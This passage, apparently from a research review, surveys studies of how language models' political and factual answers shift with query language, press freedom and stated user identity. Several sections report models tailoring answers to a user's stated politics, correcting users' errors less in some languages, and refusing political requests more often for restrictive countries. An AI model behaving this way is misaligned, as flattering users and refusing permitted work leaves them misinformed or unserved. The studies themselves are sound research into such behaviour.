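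These gaps are much larger than the ones Salnikov and colleagues found when they asked about historical events in Chinese. Their prompts supplied both national viewpoints, while Waight and colleagues asked open questions, so the model had to produce its own material. Waight and colleagues also asked about leaders and institutions, the topics on which CulturaX has the most official wording. Both differences should increase the training text's influence on the answers.

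But the two-language comparison fits the audience explanation just as well. A model that treated a question in Chinese as a sign of a mainland reader might soften its criticism of Beijing, and might also answer as if that reader were well disposed towards Russia. Larger models could show a bigger gap because they memorise more, or because they are better at inferring who is asking. Without the experiment on Llama 2, the fourth study would give little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

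### Questions that real users asked

Researchers' questions can be unnaturally direct, since few people ask a chatbot whether Mao Zedong was an autocrat. For the fifth study, Waight and colleagues therefore collected 822 prompts in Chinese from WildChat, a public record of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They translated each one into English, put both versions to the models and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The models' answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

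The researchers also examined a sample of 98 WildChat conversations in which people raised Chinese politics with ChatGPT. In these, 46 users wanted it to write something, such as a school essay, while 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore reach other readers in an essay that never mentions ChatGPT.

Prompts from real users are less controlled than questions written by researchers. Some of the political prompts in WildChat contain official phrases, such as the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation. Such a phrase may be a stronger cue in Chinese than in translation, either to the kind of text that should follow or to the user's opinions. The fifth study shows that the gap also appears with questions that researchers didn't write, but it doesn't help decide between the explanations, and it didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

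### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media is the cause, the same thing should happen in other countries where the government controls the media. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. The government of such a country has a good chance of influencing most of what people write in that language about the country's politics. The 37 include Turkmenistan and Vietnam as well as Norway and Japan, but not Russia or the Arab states.

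Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet 134 questions about each country, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders publishes yearly. Where the press was less free, the models tended to answer more favourably in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, their answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language.

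A language might have this effect for reasons unrelated to its country's government. For example, a model that writes poor Turkmen might give bland, polite answers about everything. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. In those answers, the link with press freedom largely disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat favourable to China. The original pattern held when the researchers used other measures of media freedom. It also held when they compared answers with those in Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

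The score is a slightly imperfect measure of support for the government, because roughly one question in eight was about an opposition politician and the judge chose the answer that reflected better on the country. This is a small problem, since the pattern also held when the researchers analysed the types of question separately.

Other factors that vary with press freedom are harder to identify. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from others in wealth, in how much their citizens write online and in how harshly foreign journalists cover them. People there may also express more support for their leaders, either sincerely or out of caution. If they do, a model that tailored its answers to its readers' likely opinions would produce the same pattern.

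A model's answers may even reflect what the law allows. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. The Board asked ten models for political material such as protest flyers. The models refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise governments in countries that restrict political speech, and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. The Board made its requests from Australia, yet Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia.

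Those models were responding to the country in the request, whatever they may have inferred about the user. They might soften an answer in Thai for the same reason, even if Thai state media had not influenced them. This is a conjecture, because refusing to write a flyer is different from giving a favourable description. But the possibility makes the comparison between countries weaker evidence about training text than the experiment on Llama 2, even though the comparison covers far more of the world.

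### The same tests on newer models

The paper's main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and the paper spent almost a year and a half in review. The researchers therefore repeated the audits in 2026 on models that were current when the paper appeared, and put the results on a companion website.

The site's *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from different companies judged the answers of most of the nine, which reduces the problem of models judging answers from their own company's models.

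DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap between languages. The judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of state influence, and a developer who removed the gap by forced translation might leave the influence in place.

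The *Cross-National Audit* repeats the comparison across the original 37 countries and China, and finds a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much answers in a country's own language favoured its government. A correlation of −1 would put the countries exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no such trend. Squaring −0.89 gives 0.79, so a straight line accounts for about four fifths of the variation between countries. The correlation measures how regular the pattern is, so a small effect could produce the same figure as a large one. China suggested the theory and so is not an independent test of it, but one country in 38 can't create a correlation that strong.

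Both new audits leave out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original studies sent refusals to the judge, who usually preferred the other answer. The change is sensible, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions in the comparison between countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for DeepSeek describe its behaviour on the milder ones.

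The newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones did. An increase is plausible because larger models generally memorise more, but its size is uncertain. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers previously looked for a match only at the beginning of a model's output, but now search the whole output for the best match, for old and new models alike. However, the new models could write up to four times as much, which gives more places for a match to occur, and they were explicitly told to continue the text without comment. Comparing official phrases with ordinary ones for the same model avoids these problems, and the models still complete the official phrases at least as often.

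These repeats extend the second, fourth and sixth studies, which observe models from outside. No one has extended the experiment that changed the training text to models larger than Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The new results make it very unlikely that the gap was specific to old models, but its cause is about as uncertain as before.

### English as the yardstick

Little criticism of the paper has been published, and no formal comment on it seems to have appeared. One objection, made on the blog flyingpenguin, is that English-language sources carry state narratives too, such as the traditional American account of George Washington. On this view, it is misleading to treat answers in English as neutral and only those in Chinese as distorted by propaganda.

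The objection is partly fair. A gap between two languages cannot show which answer is closer to the truth, and Zhou and Zhang's figures suggest that English answers about China may be unusually harsh. The researchers have not replied to the blog, but parts of their paper are relevant to the objection. They write that any large institution could influence a model through its text, and they repeated the comparison between countries with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The experiment on Llama 2 also does not depend on English being neutral, because it compares answers to the same Chinese questions before and after training.

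The criticism applies more strongly to some descriptions of the findings. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbots to parrot propaganda. The audits show only that one answer is more favourable than another, and both may be critical. In Zhou and Zhang's study, the average Chinese-language answer about China's problems was still negative. There is also no evidence that Beijing set out to influence American models. The researchers explain in Good Authority that governments that control the news at home may have shaped training text unintentionally, though they now have a reason to do it deliberately.

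NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. It concluded that people who ask in Mandarin run a much higher risk of seeing such claims repeated. Because the claims were plainly false, judging the Mandarin answers worse doesn't depend on anyone's view of China. Ten claims are too few to measure the gap precisely. Some of the chatbots, such as Perplexity, also search the web, so the false claims may have come from pages they had just found rather than from their training.

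## How much of the difference comes from wording and topic

Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, and rewording alone can change a model's answer, as it did with the English questions about Kashmir. Part of the difference between a model's English and Thai answers may therefore come from the translator's choices, just as a survey question can work differently in two languages.

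One way to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording is to measure how much a model's output changes when only the wording changes. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, included a version of each English question reworded in English with as few of the original words as possible. If rewording a question changes the output as much as translating it does, the change after translation is not evidence of a language effect.

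Another remedy is to use texts that already exist in several languages. Swiss voters receive an official booklet about each federal referendum, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used these texts to have nine models vote on 48 proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98 per cent of the proposals, while Mistral did so on 50 per cent. Using official texts rules out a careless translation by the researcher. But each model voted only once on each text, so the results don't show how often Mistral would change its vote if someone reworded the German booklet.

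### An axis made from the model's own arguments

*Clash of Languages* tries to separate the effects of language, topic, model and wording. It covers 16 languages, 11 models from nine developers, and 14 topics ranging from democracy to public transport, which makes 2,464 combinations. For each one, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 passages in all.

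The prompts combine phrases from a fixed set. A prompt might be to write a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation and supports environmental policies. The neutral version replaces "supporting" with a word such as "about" or "regarding". The prompts in a cell also vary in genre and aspect of the topic, so each of the ten neutral passages comes from a different request.

To place the neutral passages, the researchers first converted every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each cell they then used logistic regression, a standard way of telling two groups apart, on the 20 argued passages. It finds a weight for each number in the embedding, so that passages in favour get high totals and passages against get low ones. Finally, they applied the same weights to the neutral passages. If x is a passage's embedding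 and β the weights, its score is

s = 2 / (1 + e^(−x·β)) − 1,

which runs from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The average over the ten neutral passages is the cell's neutral point. The researchers did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

On immigration, the neutral points averaged 0.43 in German and −0.30 in Thai, where 0 is the topic's average across all languages. The models' neutral passages were therefore closer to their own case for immigration in German than in Thai.

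This method doesn't require translating the answers or deciding in advance what a neutral text looks like, but its axis changes with the language. Models hedged more when arguing against a position than for it, by an amount that varied between languages and was well above average in English and German. A heavily hedged case against immigration lies closer to the middle of the axis, which makes the neutral passages look more like opposition. The neutral point can therefore move even if the neutral text has the same meaning in both languages.

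Human readers partly confirmed the scores. Three raters judged passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and their average ratings for each topic correlated with the scores at 0.51 to 0.77. For individual passages, the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters.

### Five times the effect of the model, and 7.4 per cent of the total

The researchers then divided the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean, among its possible sources.

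| Source of variation | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.02 |
| Language and topic in combination | 6.42 |
| Topic | 3.13 |
| Model, language and topic in combination | 1.07 |
| Language | 1.01 |
| Model and language in combination | 0.26 |
| Model and topic in combination | 0.06 |
| Model | 0.04 |

The rows below the first add up to 11.98 per cent of the total variance, which the researchers call the systematic part. Language contributes 7.43 per cent of the total (1.01 + 6.42), or 62 per cent of the systematic part. The four rows that involve the model add up to 1.43 per cent of the total, or 12 per cent of the systematic part. Language therefore accounts for about five times as much variance as the choice of model.

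Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical shift caused by language is only about 2.3 times as large as the shift caused by the model. But nearly all of the model's 1.43 per cent comes from models responding differently to particular languages, while 0.10 per cent is unrelated to language.

The individual request matters a great deal, since 88 per cent of the variation is within cells. Randomness in the model's choice of words is not the main cause, because switching it off for five models lowered the share within cells only from 87.3 to 86.8 per cent. The prompts in a cell differ in which aspect of a topic they ask about as well as in wording. Some of the variation is measurement error, since the method would rank a randomly chosen passage in favour above a randomly chosen one against only about 79 per cent of the time.

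Language has only a small influence on the slant of a single passage, which depends mostly on how the request is phrased. Over many requests, however, the differences due to phrasing average out. With 1,000 differently worded requests in each language, the variance of the average due to the prompts would fall from 88 to about 0.09, on the same scale, while the 7.43 due to language would remain. Language therefore accounts for a large part of any lasting difference between what Arabic speakers and Japanese speakers read.

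The 11 models may still differ in their politics despite the low figure for the model, because the researchers drew a separate axis for each one. Two models could argue from quite different positions, and their neutral text could still fall at the same point between each model's own two sides.

### No fixed lean for each language

Particular pairings of language and topic account for 6.42 of the 7.43 per cent. Answers in a given language, such as Chinese, hardly lean one way overall. The widest gap was on democracy, where neutral Arabic passages were 1.67 units closer to the case in favour than Japanese ones. Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, in the same direction in all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics. A developer couldn't remove these differences by applying one correction to each language.

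The example of public transport counts against an explanation based on propaganda or national disputes, since few governments have an official account of the subject to defend. The researchers had expected language to matter more for topics involving values than for technical ones. Language accounted for an average of 8.1 per cent of the variance on topics involving values and 7.1 per cent on technical ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

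They also tested whether the pattern followed cultural values. They compared the neutral points on 11 topics with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and found no statistically significant correlations after correcting for the number of tests. Languages also did not group by civilisation, such as Western or Islamic. Two of the most similar pairs were Spanish with Russian and Hindi with Swahili. This counts slightly against the audience explanation, because a model that fitted its text to its readers' values should have produced some match. However, with only 16 languages, the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

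### The same translations for every model

The pattern was much the same whichever company made the model. After removing each topic's overall level, the researchers predicted each model's neutral points from the average of the other ten models. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.61, and they estimate that it would be about 0.9 without the noise from having only ten passages per cell. The models came from the United States, France, China, Canada and South Korea, so the habits of one developer can't explain the result.

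A shared translation could make the models agree closely even if language itself had no effect. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases from English once, and all 11 models received the same versions. If the Thai phrase for "migration flows" sounded slightly negative, it would push every model's answers in the same direction.

The researchers had other models check the 1,770 translated phrases. Two kinds of check both flagged 124 of them, including 94 of the 225 short expressions that set the stance, such as "supporting" or "questioning". One check suggested that 29 of those expressions might have the wrong polarity, which could reverse an argument. None of the 124 names a topic or a position. Human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged phrases when the study appeared.

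A further test replaced the neutral expressions with synonyms within each language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. The researchers argue that a different translation could explain the language effect only if it moved the neutral point much more than the synonyms did. But a new translation would change the whole prompt. If changes to three separate phrases each moved the neutral point by 0.163 independently, their combined effect would typically be about 0.28, roughly the same as changing the language. Settling this would require a second translation of all the prompts, which the study doesn't have.

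### New translations and new wording

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did make a second translation, but for only three languages and a different kind of test. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times, one statement at a time.

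The researchers treated a difference between languages as robust if it usually kept its direction when they drew new samples from the statements, which shows that it didn't come from just a few of them. Of the 30 differences, 13 passed this test. The researchers then repeated the test with new Spanish and French translations by DeepL, a translation program, and again after rewording the statements in all three languages by translating them into German and back. The table shows some of the results, with positive numbers meaning that the model was further right, or more authoritarian, than in English.

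| Model and axis | Language compared with English | Official version | New translation | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | French | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, social | French | +4.18 | +3.49 | +3.82 |
| GPT-4o, social | French | −2.41 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | French | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
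| GPT-5.2, social | French | −0.83 | −0.99 | −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic | Spanish | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, economic | Spanish | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Twelve of the 13 robust differences remained under the new translation, even though it changed 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Eleven remained after the rewording, the exceptions being GPT-3.5's economic shift in Spanish and GPT-5.2's small social shift in French. This is fairly strong evidence that the official translations did not create the differences, because a neutral rewording should have removed any that came purely from translation.

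The exact sizes of the differences are much less certain, and five new robust differences appeared in the reworded version. The English wording probably explains much of this. Rewording the English statements moved four models to the right on the economic axis by 0.9 to 2.5 units, which makes Spanish and French look further left by comparison. GPT-3.5's economic difference between Spanish and French hardly changed, from −2.66 to −2.63. The disappearance of its Spanish shift may therefore be due more to the new English statements than to Spanish.

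These differences are large enough to change which model seems more left-wing. Compared with the English order, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in Spanish or French, depending on the axis. A random order would swap five on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others. However, several models had nearly equal scores in English, so small changes could account for some of the swaps.

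Answers also varied by language on another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but often in different ways. GPT-3.5's rightward economic shift in Spanish did not appear on this test, while Mistral's leftward shift appeared on both.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also had the models answer as people with five different Argentine political identities, including a Peronist and a libertarian. If the query language worked only by suggesting a national point of view, stating one explicitly should have reduced the differences between languages. Mistral's robust differences did disappear, but Qwen, which had shown none without an identity, showed some under four of the five. Like the citizen persona in the study of territories, these identities describe the person answering rather than the person asking.

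Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found far less variation between languages. They tested 15 models, kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable under rewording, and asked those six whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Across English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, there were few significant differences between languages and many between models, whereas in *Clash of Languages* the language made more difference than the model. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

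Part of the contrast probably comes from leaving out the models most sensitive to wording and from comparing five closely related languages instead of 16 from around the world. These choices can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 was one of the six models. Its large shift in French on the Political Compass evidently depends partly on that questionnaire's questions.

Weeber and colleagues then trained two models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or right-wing. The models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This suggests that a political leaning learned in English can carry over to related languages, so a developer's choices in post-training may affect users who never write in English.

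### The developer's country

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared the effect of the developer's region with that of the query language. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of six languages each model supported. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourably its description portrayed the person.

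Descriptions were more favourable to people sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union both when written in Russian and when produced by models from Russian developers. Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' choices matter as well as the text available in each language. One of them, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

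The study can't show whether the query language or the model's developer has the larger influence, because the two overlap. Three of the nine models that answered in Russian came from Russian developers and were otherwise tested only in English, so the Russian average partly reflects the developer's influence. The starkest contrasts were between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English, which differ in both language and developer.

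Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, separated them better. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles so that a preference for the defender wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a country.

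In English, post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Qwen 2.5 changed most, from near neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. No other Chinese model ended up clearly pro-China. With only seven models, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

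Asking in Chinese rather than English made all seven base models more favourable to China, by between 0.06 and 0.81 in log odds, although two of those readings are doubtful for technical reasons. After post-training, asking in Chinese made five models more favourable to China and two, including Qwen, less favourable. The average effect in the post-trained models was small enough that it could have arisen by chance. This fits the corpus explanation better than sycophancy, which post-training should strengthen.

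Claude translated the incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so a base model could be continuing that style when it sides with China. Rewording the final question in three ways didn't change the direction of the results for the two models tested, but the incidents themselves kept the Xinhua style. Nobody has repeated the test with Chinese text in a neutral style.

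The developer's country probably matters most when a question concerns that country or its rivals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 66 models answered a questionnaire on Swiss policy in German, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Most of the topics in *Clash of Languages*, such as healthcare and education, also give a Chinese or American developer no obvious national side to take, so we can't assume that its small figure for the choice of model applies to questions about Taiwan or Crimea.

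## Telling the model who is asking without changing the language

Most of the experiments so far changed the apparent reader and the language at once. To test the audience explanation, a researcher has to change the reader and keep the language the same. This is easy, since a user can write in English, "I'm from Turkey."

Many studies that seem to tell the model who is asking actually tell it whom to imitate. In the dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands, for example, a researcher can tell the model to answer as a Turkish citizen. If the user instead mentions being Turkish and asks which country is right, the model still has to give its own answer, so a shift towards Turkey's position would be adaptation to the user. The personas in the study of disputed territories and the Argentine identities that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used were both roles for the model to play.

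Imitation shows what a model associates with a nationality. A model needs such associations to adapt its answers to a user's nationality, but it can predict what Turks tend to think without giving Turkish users the answers they would like to hear.

### Answering as a citizen

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues were among the first to compare naming a country in the prompt with changing the prompt's language. They gave a model from Anthropic 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international opinion surveys. In one version they added "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" In another they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

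Naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect, and when the questions were in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians.

The added sentence makes the prompt a request for a prediction, and the correct prediction for Russia differs from the one for the United States. Even a model that never adapted to its users would give two different answers, so the difference doesn't show that the model deferred to Russians when it knew their nationality.

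The predictions were also crude. The model, when answering for Russia, gave a probability of 73.9 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable", but only about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer.

For translation, Durmus and colleagues measured only whether answers moved towards national averages, so the answers could have changed a good deal in some other direction. The result also comes from a single model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans.

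In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) made a similar comparison for the war in Ukraine. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, to rate the sentiment of short statements from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). The statements came in pairs, one describing Russia doing something and the other describing Ukraine doing the same thing. The researchers either told the model in English to respond as a citizen of one country, or gave it the statement in Russian or Ukrainian.

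The language of the statement made only a marginal difference, while telling the model to answer as a citizen of a particular country had a stronger effect. Every model gave positive statements about Russia much lower scores when told to answer as a Ukrainian.

The comparison is biased against finding an effect of language, though. The researchers translated the statement but left the instructions in English, which weakens any hint that the user is Russian. The prompt also included the statement, so the model didn't have to recall anything. If the query language works mainly by changing what a model recalls, this test would miss most of the effect.

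In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied language and persona independently. They gave 20 models two surveys of moral values in English or Chinese, and either told each model that it was Chinese or American, or didn't mention its nationality. They scored how closely the answers resembled those of Chinese and American people, from −1 (the opposite pattern of answers) to 1 (the same pattern).

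When the models were asked in the language of the people surveyed, the similarity between the models' answers and those people's answers rose by 0.042 on one survey and 0.017 on the other. Giving the models a matching persona raised it by 0.038 and 0.014. Both effects are small. On the first survey, the answers of models without a persona were 0.30 more similar to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's.

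On average, the query language had about the same effect whichever nationality the prompt named. If Chinese mattered only because it suggested a Chinese identity, telling the model that it was American should have removed most of the effect. The query language evidently affects answers in some other way too, at least in surveys of values. But Haslett and colleagues assigned the nationality to the model and did not describe the user.

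### Facts with more than one right answer

Personas can also change answers to factual questions. A question about the nationality of someone with two nationalities has more than one correct answer, and Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, found that the answer a model gives often depends on the query language. Manev collected repeated answers from four models and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. Answers differed most between languages for people's occupations and cities of origin, and much less for capital cities.

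Manev then questioned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in English, but told it to take the perspective of German, Spanish or Bulgarian speakers. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved towards those it gave in the other language. The model could therefore retrieve those answers in English, but normally selected different ones. Manev concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection. *Location Not Found* (2026) also distinguishes retrieving knowledge from selecting the cultural frame from which to retrieve it.

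This counts against recall failure as the whole explanation for such facts. It doesn't prove the audience explanation, because two different causes can produce the same answers. Manev also moved the model's English answers towards the German ones without describing any person, by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state. Manev had calculated these numbers by contrasting the answers the model preferred in the two languages.

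### Describing the user

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models questions and changed only who the asker claimed to be. The main test used 500 questions from American opinion surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, they recorded whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

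| What the user mentions | Answers closer to Democrats (%, range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77 |
| Being a progressive Democrat | 85–93 |
| Being a conservative Republican | 14–43 |

When the user claimed to be an academic testing AI, the results stayed within five points of those with no user description. The change therefore depends on the politics in the description, and it is large enough to reverse the apparent leaning of all six models.

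The wording was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model could read the first four words as an instruction to answer like a Republican, which would make its answer another imitation. One of Törnberg and Schimmel's two arguments against that reading is that the further left a model was by default, the further right it tended to move (a correlation of 0.80). They think a model obeying an instruction would show the opposite pattern. But the correlation fits both readings, because if all six models had obeyed the same instruction, they would have ended up in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

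Their other, better argument comes from asking the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". The models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75 per cent of the time when the user was not described, and 19 per cent of the time when the user was a conservative Republican. The version with no description did not instruct the models to play a role, so they had some expectation about an undescribed user. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the asker claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, a claim that is harder to read as an instruction to play a role.

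As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's prediction of what someone wants to hear doesn't show that the prediction caused its answer. Still, it would be worth asking models in other languages what the person wants to hear. If a model predicted that a Turkish speaker and a Greek speaker would want different answers about the Aegean, it would at least be making the prediction that the audience explanation requires.

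*Framing the Narrative* tested a wider range of user descriptions. The researchers created 2,700 short biographies that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and placed them before survey questions on topics such as immigration, gun control and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Eight models gave enough usable answers to analyse.

All eight models' answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between the answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education had small and uneven effects. Each explained at most 2 per cent of the variation that the other characteristics left unexplained, compared with 10 to 37 per cent for ideology.

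These models therefore responded strongly to an opinion the user stated and only weakly to characteristics that suggested one. The query language usually only suggests an opinion too, since a question in Turkish doesn't state a view about the Aegean. This makes sycophancy a less likely explanation for the effect of query language. But the biographies did not mention nationality, which may predict someone's view of a territorial dispute much better than age predicts their view of gun control. The test was also entirely in English and measured opinions, not facts.

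### Guessing who is asking from earlier messages

Users seldom introduce themselves with a list of characteristics. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a new question at the end of each. The questions included 132 on politically charged facts, such as whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, had to answer yes or no.

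The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the answer "yes" and compared it across groups of users. Both models gave women and Hispanic users more of the answers American liberals would expect than they gave men and white users. They gave older users and Black users more of the conservative answers.

Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so the result for Black users seems strange if the models were inferring users' opinions. But most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the models may have been responding to signs of something other than American politics.

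The effects were consistent but small. For gender and ethnicity they were at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would raise a probability from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Kearney and colleagues also report that in some parts of the study, which also covered medicine, law, benefits and salaries, some groups got significantly different answers on more than half the questions, but with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

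The study also leaves unclear what the models responded to. The conversations came from an existing collection in which many participants were asked to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity or politics. A model that shifted its answer might have been agreeing with an opinion from earlier in the conversation rather than reacting to how the person wrote. The study shows that information about a user can change answers to factual questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the user's opinions from the effect of their identity.

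### Stating a nationality in a conflict

The closest test of the sycophancy explanation is in an appendix to *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026). The paper assigns fictional war crimes and other violations of international law, most of them set in the future, to real pairs of rival countries such as Armenia and Azerbaijan. It asks seven open-weight models to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side. The user's message began with "I'm a law student from" followed by the name of the attacking or the targeted country.

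Claude then compared each pair of answers without seeing how the user had been described. It judged which answer was more favourable to the attacker. For each model, the researchers calculated

index = share of pairs that shifted towards the user's country − share that shifted away from it.

An index of 1 would mean that every answer shifted towards the user's country. The seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.12, and only the highest score, from the largest Qwen model, was statistically significant. That model shifted towards the user's country in 21 per cent of pairs and away from it in 9 per cent. MiniMax-M2.7 shifted more often in both directions, towards the user's country in 33 per cent of pairs and away from it in 23 per cent.

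Mentioning a nationality clearly changed the answers, but most of the changes were not in the user's favour. This is fairly strong evidence that models don't generally side with whatever country a user seems to come from. Counting the changes without checking their direction would not have shown this.

The prompt contained all the facts, so the test didn't show whether models recall different facts for different readers. A model might judge an invented attack impartially and still pick different facts for a Russian reader when asked who invented the radio. Describing the user as a law student may also have encouraged neutral answers.

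### Agreeing with errors in different languages

Sycophancy may vary with the query language, in which case tests in English could underestimate it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models respond to questions that contain a factual error. Four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicitly contradicted the error less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. Five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi.

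Part of this may be politeness. A model can correct someone indirectly, and the study counts indirect correction separately. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) shows how wording could matter. In one of its questions, the user believes that cricket is India's national sport and the model has to choose between agreeing and naming hockey. The researchers made a literal Hindi translation and a culturally adapted one, in which "I think" became a more deferential phrase closer to "I have faith". They conclude that cultural adaptation drives the difference in sycophancy between the languages. (The example isn't ideal, because India's government has said that the country has no official national sport.)

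*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure called language-exclusive sycophancy, which counts cases where a model agrees with the user in one language but disagrees or stays neutral in every other. With only one answer per language, this measure would be sensitive to chance.

But a general reluctance to contradict people in Hindi can't explain most of the results on contested questions. It would make a model agree more readily with any claim written in Hindi, whether the claim favoured India or Pakistan. The questions about radio, the Aegean and airstrikes contained no claim to agree with, yet the answers still tended to favour one side. Sycophancy could explain that only if the model first guessed the user's opinion from the language.

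### Native-speaker personas and native languages

If a model treats Korean mainly as a sign that the user is Korean, then mentioning a Korean in an English prompt should produce much the same answer as asking in Korean. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a formula:

gap = P(local answer | English question with the place stated) − P(local answer | translated question).

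A gap of zero means that translating the question produces the local answer as often as stating the place does. A positive gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not have inferred the place from the language, or it may have inferred the place but failed to retrieve the answer in that language.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two prompts on 600 requests for personal advice, such as how to deal with a boyfriend who always replies "I didn't mean to". Eight models answered either in one of twelve languages or in English as a native speaker of that language. In a separate test, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation, which Won and Hu call redirection.

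| How the models answered | Confrontation (%) | Redirection (%) |
|---|---|---|
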